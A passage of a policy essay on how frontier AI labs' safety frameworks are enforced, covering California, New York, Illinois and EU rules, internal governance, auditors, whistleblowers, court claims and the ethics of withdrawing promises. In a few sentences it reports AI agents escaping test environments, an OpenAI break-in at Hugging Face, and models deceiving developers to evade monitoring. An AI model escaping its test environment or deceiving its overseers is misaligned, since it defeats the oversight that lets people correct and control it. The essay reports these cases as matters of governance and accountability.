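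SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. Google's 22-day delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably break this rule today. Calling the release "experimental" would not help Google much, because the law's definition of deployment excludes only releases made mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

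New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version dropped the ban, cut the fines by 90% and largely adopted California's approach. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also requires a yearly outside audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers will offer their most advanced models in all of them.

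The European Union's AI Act obliges companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models. A company can show that it does so by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025, and following its chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign at all. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

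| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the lab must promise | A public framework on ten subjects, with limits it chooses | A similar public framework | A similar public framework, with a yearly outside audit | A framework for the regulator that defines acceptable risk |
| Is breaking its own framework a violation? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not automatically, but it can be evidence of a breach of the Act |
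| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

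Violations of the American laws are civil, so nobody goes to prison for them. The fines are also small. SB 53's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law treats as large. If delaying a model would cost a lab $100 million, the lab would save $99 million by releasing it and paying that fine, though it would also face a lawsuit and bad publicity. In Europe, a company with revenue of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion.

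California had considered a stricter version of SB 53. Late changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Lawmakers also exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and let companies send assessments of their internal models to the state confidentially instead of publishing them. A committee of the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

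Another change narrowed the range of incidents that companies must report. A loss of control now counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. When a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the incident can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so the company might not have had to report it.

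### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have fined a lab for breaking its own framework. In February 2026, *Fortune* reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of violating its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it treated as High in cybersecurity, without certain safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, and acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

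The dispute shows how much a vague framework can protect a company even when the law requires the company to follow it. To win, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the critics' interpretation of the framework was right, and OpenAI, which wrote it, would argue the opposite.

In November, California's attorney general announced a lawsuit over OpenAI's agents escaping from test environments, and the case may lead to a more important ruling. The state is asking for a court order, but SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, so that request probably rests on other laws.

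### The advantage of promising less

Suppose two labs release similar models under a law like SB 53. Lab A's framework promises thirty days of outside testing, and Lab B's promises whatever testing it considers appropriate. If Lab A tests for twenty-five days and Lab B for only five, Lab A has broken the law and Lab B probably hasn't. Lab A then has a reason to make its promise as vague as Lab B's when it next revises its framework.

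A lab can also avoid a violation by revising its framework first. SB 53 allows this as long as the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company could apparently weaken a rule on the day of a launch and explain the change four weeks later. Because the law discourages breaking a commitment much more than rewriting one, a lab under pressure has a good reason to rewrite.

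The duty to explain still has some value. A company that admits it removed a test because its model would have failed invites trouble, and one that gives a false reason risks a separate violation. Staff who know the true reason also have legal protection if they report a serious danger. But a company can often give an honest reason that doesn't embarrass it, such as that the tests are immature.

### Anthropic's two documents

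Anthropic's response to SB 53 is one test of this incentive. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements. The framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy that could go further than the law or differ from it.

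This separation limits what the state can enforce. If Anthropic breaks a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, it can argue that it has still complied with the framework that matters under SB 53. The state could reply that the policy is also a framework, because the law defines the term broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the policy seems to fit that definition. But SB 53 requires a company to have "a" framework, and Anthropic has specified which document that is. No court appears to have settled the point.

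The law also covers the policy in part. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If Anthropic said that it had carried out an assessment required by its voluntary policy and knew that it hadn't, the attorney general could sue. The attorney general probably couldn't sue if Anthropic openly announced that it would no longer carry out such assessments, because the announcement would be true.

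There is a good argument for keeping two documents, a modest one with legal force and a bolder one without it. A lab may want to try an ambitious rule before it knows whether anyone can follow it, and its lawyers would probably veto the rule if every failure could lead to a fine. But the promises people care about most, such as the competitor clauses on delay, may then stay in the unenforceable document.

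SB 53 does not easily explain why Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause in February 2026. The company had already put its legal commitments in a separate document, so keeping the pledge would have added little risk of a fine. Karnofsky had also been working on the change since before California passed the law. The incentive to promise less is clearer in Anthropic's decision to separate its legal commitments from its other pledges. OpenAI made a similar split in May, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators and kept its Preparedness Framework alongside it.

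### Minimum content and outside audits

One remedy is to set a minimum that every framework must meet. If the law required at least ten days of outside testing, Lab B's five days would violate it. Lab A could still cut its promise from thirty days to ten, so the minimum has to be high enough to be worthwhile even if no lab exceeds it.

The EU code comes closer to this than the American laws do. A company that signs it must define measurable risk levels, say which it would accept and why, and go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable. It must also use independent evaluators, with some exceptions. The company still proposes its own limits, but the Commission's AI Office can find them inadequate. Under SB 53, by contrast, the state mainly checks that a framework covers the required subjects and that the company follows it.

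The code's publication requirements are weaker. Companies send their frameworks to the AI Office but need to publish summaries only where this helps to reduce the risks. Mistral, which missed the Seoul deadline for a public framework, could satisfy the code without publishing its full framework.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a detailed minimum might include. It has sections on the qualifications and resources of the teams that test models, on evidence that safeguards work, and on who is responsible for each risk. A lawmaker could require such details without choosing a single capability threshold. States could also borrow Europe's rules. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat developers as having met one of its requirements if they had a comparable safety protocol and agreed to be bound by the EU's.

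Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of AI developers' compliance with their own frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. According to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft, the audits are annual, and the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the full results go to the state. These audits should help with the promises that outsiders have found hardest to check, such as the security of weights.

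However, an auditor who only compares a lab's conduct with its own framework will pass Lab B and fail Lab A. The auditor would also have to judge whether the framework is adequate, using a standard that lawmakers would need to set. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so a firm that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The state could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors or by limiting how many years one firm may work for the same lab.

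Lawmakers could also make revision harder by requiring ninety days' notice before a company weakens its framework, unless the state approves an emergency exception. And they could encourage ambitious targets by lowering the fine for a company that misses its own target but exceeds the legal minimum. Lab A, with its twenty-five days, would then risk much less by promising thirty.

### The case against binding rules

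Laws go out of date faster than company policies. SB 53's computing threshold is an example. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer that needs 10²⁶ operations to train a model today will need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ to train an equally capable one in two years, which is below the threshold. To address this, California requires its Department of Technology to recommend new definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature still has to act on them.

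The usual answer to this objection is to let labs write their own frameworks. A lab can then replace an outdated test in a week, without waiting for a vote, but it can also replace a test that has become inconvenient. A legislature that tries to prevent changes made for convenience will also slow down the useful ones. Which matters more depends on how often labs revise their rules for bad reasons. Anthropic's framework has had nine versions in less than three years, with plausible examples of both kinds of change.

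Opponents also argue that binding rules would help China, since an American or European law can't bind a Chinese lab that does no business there. This argument is strong against the rules that would restrain labs most. A duty to delay a model for six months, for example, could use up most of the American lead that Amodei describes. But the argument is weak against the laws that states have passed, because writing a framework and reporting incidents takes a small team and delays nothing, unless the framework itself calls for a delay.

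The remaining objection is that large companies will use regulation to keep out small ones. The American laws address this fairly well, because their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller start-ups have lighter duties in California and don't have to write a framework. But established companies can also benefit by shaping their own standards. The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. If Congress later writes those practices into law, six companies will have drafted much of it, and they have little reason to include rules they would struggle to meet.

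### Federal proposals

Congress has passed no comparable law. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that when Newsom signed the bill, he presented it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework. The Trump administration prefers a single federal policy with fewer duties. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration's recommendations to Congress, archived in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), include overriding state laws that the administration considers too burdensome. Congress had not enacted the recommendations when AGORA collected the text in July.

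Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed much stricter rules. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. A company that deployed one anyway would owe at least $1 million a day, or at least $365 million over a year, so it would be far less likely to treat the fine as a routine expense.

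On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published a confidential draft of a bill that Anthropic had written and been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

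That standard of proof would be very hard to meet, since Anthropic often can't tell from its own tests whether a model is dangerous. That uncertainty was enough for the company to apply its level 3 safeguards in 2025, but under the draft the government couldn't act on it. Anthropic's wish to involve a judge is understandable, since the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk for refusing a demand. A bill could keep the judge but lower the standard, for example by letting the government hold back a model for a few weeks if the developer can't show that it ran the tests it promised.

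The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The exact wording matters because the duty to comply with a published framework exists only in state law. If Congress replaced the state laws with only a duty to publish a framework, a lab could again break its own rules without breaking the law, as long as it didn't lie about it.

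## Who can hold a lab to its word?

The state laws on AI cover most voluntary commitments only partly or not at all. Examples include Anthropic's promises about competitors and its promise to keep old models' weights. If a lab broke such a promise, someone would have to find out, judge whether it was a breach, and penalise the lab. Rost takes three similar conditions of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: others can observe what an organisation does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. For promises, it also matters who is allowed to change them.

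### Inside Anthropic

An Anthropic engineer who suspects that a Risk Report leaves out a bad test result may be able to check, because the company shows the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance could read it, but most of them now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that it was growing and that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. It's still hard to hide something from 200 readers, although the policy doesn't say how Anthropic chooses them.

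The engineer can complain anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the engineer must be able to send it to a board member. Anthropic promises to record what its investigation finds and to protect the engineer from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all complaints, including those the company found baseless, so managers can't easily hide one.

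An impartial judge is harder to find. The Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the policy, approves decisions about models, and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". If the engineer thinks the officer approved a model too early and the officer reads the policy differently, only the chief executive and the board can overrule the officer, and the chief executive will usually have approved the same decision.

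The board can dismiss executives, which is the most serious penalty available inside the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has some influence over the board. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said the trustees would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of the directors. It also said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The board must consult the trustees before changing the policy, but doesn't need their consent.

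The yearly outside review of compliance covers procedure, "not substantive outcomes". A reviewer should notice if the board never approved a report that needed its approval, but would not assess whether the report's rating of a risk as low was correct.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, so anyone who keeps advising against launches depends on the leadership for reappointment. The leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse the leadership's decisions. Employees may ask for a summary of test results and the group's advice, with limits for highly sensitive information.

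OpenAI's leadership can change the Preparedness Framework after hearing from the advisory group, without the board's prior approval. The rule is slightly stricter for the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements. The legal department oversees changes to that framework and presents important ones to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", a phrase that does not require the committee's consent.

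That committee can halt a release, which makes it the strongest check inside any of the three companies. But in November 2025 it had only four part-time members and no permanent staff to supervise a company with thousands of employees. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on AI safety in government. He should be able to ask better questions than most directors, though he will depend on OpenAI's staff for much of his information.

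Outsiders can't even be sure how those staff are organised. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

A recent case shows how loose a revision rule can be. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. As Astra approached that level in August 2026, the company was planning a rewrite, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version before it confirmed Astra's rating on 1 September. It broke no commitment, because it had only stated an expectation, but its staff had to handle the company's first Critical model under rules it had expected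 to update by then.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the company's internal governance in one paragraph. An "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk from a model is acceptable, but the framework doesn't identify it. Google (2026) gives some of the missing detail in a separate report. A Launch Review forum approves model releases, and a council of senior managers and Alphabet directors considers artificial general intelligence. The company promises to assess its own compliance with the framework at least once a year, but doesn't promise to publish the result. A critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and finds that the framework relies on internal judgment.

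| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds out? | At least 200 staff, and the board every quarter | Staff who ask for a summary | The framework doesn't say |
| Who judges? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and the Trust | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Who can impose a cost? | The board, and indirectly the Trust | The board and the foundation's committee | The framework doesn't say |
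| Who may change the promise? | The board, after consulting the Trust | The leadership, with advice | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review changes |

At all three companies, executives or internal committees normally decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's arrangements are the most detailed, so its staff and reviewers have more rules to hold it to. Google's procedures may be equally good, but outsiders haven't seen them and so can't rely on them.

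### How independent are the auditors?

An outside auditor can judge a lab more freely than its own staff can, provided the auditor doesn't depend on the lab's goodwill. Anthropic requires that any organisation reviewing its Risk Reports, the individual reviewers and their superiors have no financial interest in the company. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. The organisation's income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

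These are good rules, but they deal with money and friendship better than with access. An evaluator that takes no payment still needs a lab to let it in, and the lab could refuse to do so again after a harsh report. Few organisations can do this work, so they tend to deal with the same companies repeatedly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR also reviews Anthropic's reports, and Apollo has tested Google's models.

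Having several clients makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them and helps it compare labs. But people in such a small field may expect to work for a lab one day. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. A cooling-off period usually makes someone wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits.

Financial auditing had the same problem. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States required the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years and restricted the other services an auditor could sell to the same client. A lab could go further by giving an evaluator access for a fixed term of several years and agreeing not to end it early without the consent of a body such as the Trust. The evaluator could then publish an unwelcome report without risking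 its access during that term.

### Staff who speak up

Employees often learn of a breach before any auditor does, but whether they tell anyone depends partly on what they have signed. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders describes agreements under which he and other staff leaving OpenAI could lose vested shares worth millions of dollars if they said anything negative about the company. He says OpenAI kept the agreements secret from current employees, refused to negotiate, and took steps to undo them only after they became public and people inside and outside the company objected.

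Saunders points out that OpenAI could have fired a member of the Safety Advisory Group who disagreed with a launch, and then used the member's shares to extract a promise not to discuss the dispute with the public or the government. In practice, the group would have had little of the independence it had on paper.

Anthropic now promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. If an agreement does include such a clause, the employee may reveal that it exists. The second promise matters because a secret clause can silence people without outsiders knowing to ask about it.

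The law protects some disclosures too. California's SB 53 protects certain staff who report serious dangers or violations of the act. But general whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something illegal, and breaking a voluntary promise may be legal. An engineer who tells a newspaper that the lab skipped a promised test could therefore have less protection than one who reports unpaid overtime.

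Anthropic's listing on the stock market partly closes this gap for its own staff. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders, and companies may not obstruct reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If Anthropic told investors that it had run a test and an engineer knew that it hadn't, the engineer could report this to the SEC.

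### Taking a broken promise to court

No court appears to have decided whether a lab must keep a voluntary promise about catastrophic risk. Lawyers could try several older kinds of claim. The table outlines the relevant American law.

| Claim | Who could sue | What they would have to prove | Would "we may revise this policy" defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practices | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state attorney general; in many states, customers who lost money | A statement likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them | Not if the lab broke the policy while it was in force; probably if it openly revised the policy first |
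| Securities fraud | The SEC, or investors who traded the shares | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors; in most cases also intent or recklessness; for private investors, a resulting loss | Not if the lab misdescribed what it was doing |
| Breach of contract | The other party to the contract | An agreement that includes the promise, and a breach | Usually, unless the contract fixes the wording or requires notice |
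| Promissory estoppel (enforcing a promise because someone relied on it) | A person who relied on the promise and suffered for it | A clear promise, reliance that the lab should have expected, and an injustice if the court does nothing | Often, because relying on the promise becomes less reasonable |
| Misuse of charitable assets | An attorney general; sometimes a donor or director | That someone used a charity's assets against its purpose | No, because the purpose doesn't come from the policy |

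Deception law works best against a lab that makes false claims about what it does now. If a lab says it tests every model for thirty days but stops after five, the FTC has to show that the claim would matter to customers, but not that anyone meant to deceive them. A hospital or bank may well choose a supplier based on its safety policy, but someone who uses a chatbot for recipes probably doesn't.

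An FTC case from 2004 suggests that revising a policy doesn't always release a company from the old one. Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons, had promised not to share its customers' personal information. It later changed its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information it had already collected. The FTC called this unfair, and the company settled. A lab's promise about future models is different, because customers haven't handed over anything that the lab can later misuse. They could argue that they paid for a service because of the promise, but the comparison with Gateway's case is much weaker.

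Investors have stronger rights after a share sale. If the registration document contains a seriously false statement, buyers can sue the company without proving intent. But courts often treat ethical commitments as aspirations. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had violated its ethics code, partly because publishing a code isn't a claim that everyone obeys it. A lab's statement that it completed a particular review would be easier to challenge than its statement that it takes safety seriously.

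Securities law is also poorly suited to enforcing a lab's promises because it protects shareholders, who may profit when the lab breaks an expensive promise and releases a model early. They can sue only if they lose money, for example because the share price falls when the breach becomes public. The threat of a lawsuit therefore encourages a lab to describe its commitments accurately, but gives it much less reason to make demanding ones.

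A safety promise can be enforceable if it is written into a contract. A large customer, for example, could attach a dated copy of the lab's safety framework and require ninety days' notice of changes. An employee would usually have to argue that a published policy became part of their employment contract. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), a telephone company had promised its managers job security unless business conditions changed in a specified way, then cancelled the policy without that change. California's Supreme Court allowed this because the policy had lasted a reasonable time, the company had given reasonable notice, and the cancellation didn't take away benefits the managers had already earned.

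That decision would probably help a lab that withdrew its pause pledge before the trigger occurred. It would help less if the lab gave no advance notice, which Anthropic's policy allows, because an employee could then argue that the change was unreasonable. The employee would still need to show a personal loss, and a court would be more likely to award money than to order the lab to stop training.

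Towns and governments that rely on a company's promise have also had trouble enforcing it. In the early 1990s General Motors decided to move production away from a plant in Ypsilanti, Michigan, that had received tax breaks. A trial judge ordered the company to stay because the town had relied on its statements about jobs. An appeals court reversed the order in 1993, finding that the statements were what companies usually say when they ask for tax relief, not a promise. A government that held off regulating because of a lab's voluntary commitments would face the same objection if it sued, and could more easily pass a law.

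### Musk's case against OpenAI

Elon Musk brought the best-known claim that a lab had abandoned its founding purpose. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, when it was only a nonprofit, and accused its leaders of turning it into a moneymaking company without his knowledge. He sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of aiding the breach through its $10 billion investment in 2023.

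On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. The claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

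The verdict concerned a time limit, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* calls such a verdict "a statement about timing, not purpose". OpenAI won, but it can't fairly say that the jury approved of its conversion.

The three-year limit on claims for breach of charitable trust is a serious obstacle for similar cases. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports that the judge had earlier refused to dismiss the case as too late, because Musk's version of events put his claims within the limit. When a company drifts from its purpose over many years, people may disagree about when it went too far. A plaintiff may not have enough evidence to sue until the breach is clear, and by then the deadline may have passed.

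Charity law also does little to control a lab that was never a charity, such as Anthropic. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a duty to consider its public purpose. In Delaware, shareholders who own at least 2 percent of a listed public benefit corporation, or $2 million in shares if that is less, can sue to enforce this duty. A few wealthy critics could therefore bring a case against Anthropic. They would probably struggle to win, because Delaware law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve. Nobody appears to have brought such a claim over an AI safety commitment.

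None of these claims does much for a person who isn't a customer, investor, employee or donor but lives in a city that a misused model could help someone attack. Before an attack, that person could mostly just complain. Survivors could later sue for negligence and use the lab's broken policy as evidence that it had known what precautions to take.

### To whom does a lab owe its promise?

If a woman promises to drive a friend to the airport, the friend can release her from the promise, but nobody can release a lab from a promise to the public. The lab's employees may be happy to release it, but they can't speak for officials who relied on the same promise, let alone for everyone who would be at risk.

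The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), distinguishes two duties. If you carelessly lead people to expect something, you must take reasonable steps to keep them from losing out as a result, and a timely warning may be enough. If you deliberately assure people who want that assurance, a warning is normally not enough, and you must do what you said unless they release you or you have a special justification.

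A lab that publishes its current practices mainly has the first duty. A lab that cites a commitment to recruit worried researchers or reassure officials has taken on the second, at least towards those people. It can't fairly tell them afterwards that they should have read the clause about revisions. How much it owes them depends partly on how prominently it mentioned that clause when it asked for their trust.

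People who bear the risk have a different claim, which doesn't depend on a promise. A chemical company owes its neighbours reasonable care even if it has never published a safety policy. Similarly, a lab still has a duty to avoid killing people after it withdraws a promise to test whether a model can help with weapons.

### Who should set the threshold?

That duty raises the question of how much risk is too much. Most frameworks let the lab decide, though many of the people who might die have no stake in the company.

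Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model would bring the lab $5 billion and its users another $5 billion. A catastrophe would cost the world $20 trillion and destroy the lab, which is worth $1 trillion. If *p* is the chance of a catastrophe, the release is worth it for the lab alone as long as

$5 billion > *p* × $1 trillion, or *p* < 1/200.

For everyone together, it is worth it only if

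$10 billion > *p* × $20 trillion, or *p* < 1/2,000.

A lab that considered only its own interests would accept ten times as much risk as the public should. Saunders suggests that benefits might need to be about ten times the costs, to allow for errors in the estimates. This would lower the limit to 1 in 20,000.

Lab leaders don't consider only their own interests, and some founded their companies because they feared a catastrophe, but Saunders doubts that this is enough. He argues that people who have spent years building something and making it safe find it hard to think critically about its dangers, so the decision needs at least some people without a conflict of interest. He saw this difficulty at OpenAI, where the first draft of the Preparedness Framework didn't say whether the company would release a model it knew had reached the Critical level. A senior executive asked whether staff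 couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release High or Critical models unless OpenAI could reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted one. But the chief executive remained the main judge of whether the risk was low enough.

Labs understand their models better than anyone else, which is the best argument for letting them set the threshold. But it only supports letting them estimate the risk, not choose how much risk other people must accept. Aviation separates these tasks. Regulators require a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be extremely improbable, on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, and the manufacturer has to show that its design meets the standard. Nobody can yet calculate the risk from an AI model nearly this precisely, but a public body could still set the limit and decide what evidence would be good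 enough.

A government may also choose badly. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove limits, and a regulator under pressure to beat China could accept a risk that most citizens would reject. A public threshold should therefore be a minimum that labs may exceed. Under Rost's test of non-domination, an idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, people must be able to effectively challenge decisions that affect them. Moving a decision from a company to a secretive government office would still fail that test.

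### When keeping a promise would do harm

Keeping a promise may hurt the people it was meant to protect. Suppose a lab has promised thirty days of outside testing before any release, and on the third day a deadly epidemic begins. The model could help researchers design a vaccine, and most people would want the lab to give those researchers access at once. But an exception should go no further than is needed to avoid the harm. Vaccine research doesn't require a general launch, so the epidemic wouldn't justify selling the model to everyone on the fourth day.

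Real cases are less clear, because a lab's leaders usually benefit from concluding that a promise has become harmful. It can help to check whether people with no stake in the launch agree after seeing the evidence, and whether the lab could have foreseen the problem. Unlike an epidemic, competition from less careful companies is predictable, so a lab that didn't mention competitors in its promise has a weaker excuse when they appear.

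If a pause would leave the world in greater danger, keeping a promise to pause doesn't help the people at risk. But even a lab that is right to break its promise owes something to those who relied on it. A doctor who misses a friend's wedding to treat an emergency still owes the friend an apology, and perhaps the cost of the meal.

### What a lab owes when it withdraws a promise

The people who relied on a promise need enough notice to change their plans. An engineer might find another job in three months, but a legislature that had put off a bill could need a year or more. A lab could publish a proposed withdrawal, invite objections and keep the old rule in force in the meantime. Keeping the rule in force matters most if the event that triggers it might occur before the notice period ends.

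A lab that drops a promise should also explain why, in enough detail for others to test its reasons. "The landscape has changed" is too vague. The lab should say which assumption failed, what evidence showed this, and what would persuade it to restore the promise, and it should publish this where people will see it. Anthropic now explains clearly in its changelog that it dropped the promise to define ASL-4 in advance because capability thresholds don't come in neat groups, but journalists were still asking about the dropped promise in May 2025.

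When a lab replaces a commitment, the replacement should serve the people who lose the original protection. Anthropic's Risk Reports and Roadmap are useful, but they don't offer what the pledge to pause offered people who had counted on the company to stop. A shorter pause, or an outside body with the power to order one, would have been a closer substitute.

A lab that breaks a promise can't make up for every loss, but it can reduce the harm. It could let employees who joined because of the promise leave with their shares and speak freely about why they left. The more people had relied on the promise, the more the company would stand to lose by doing this.
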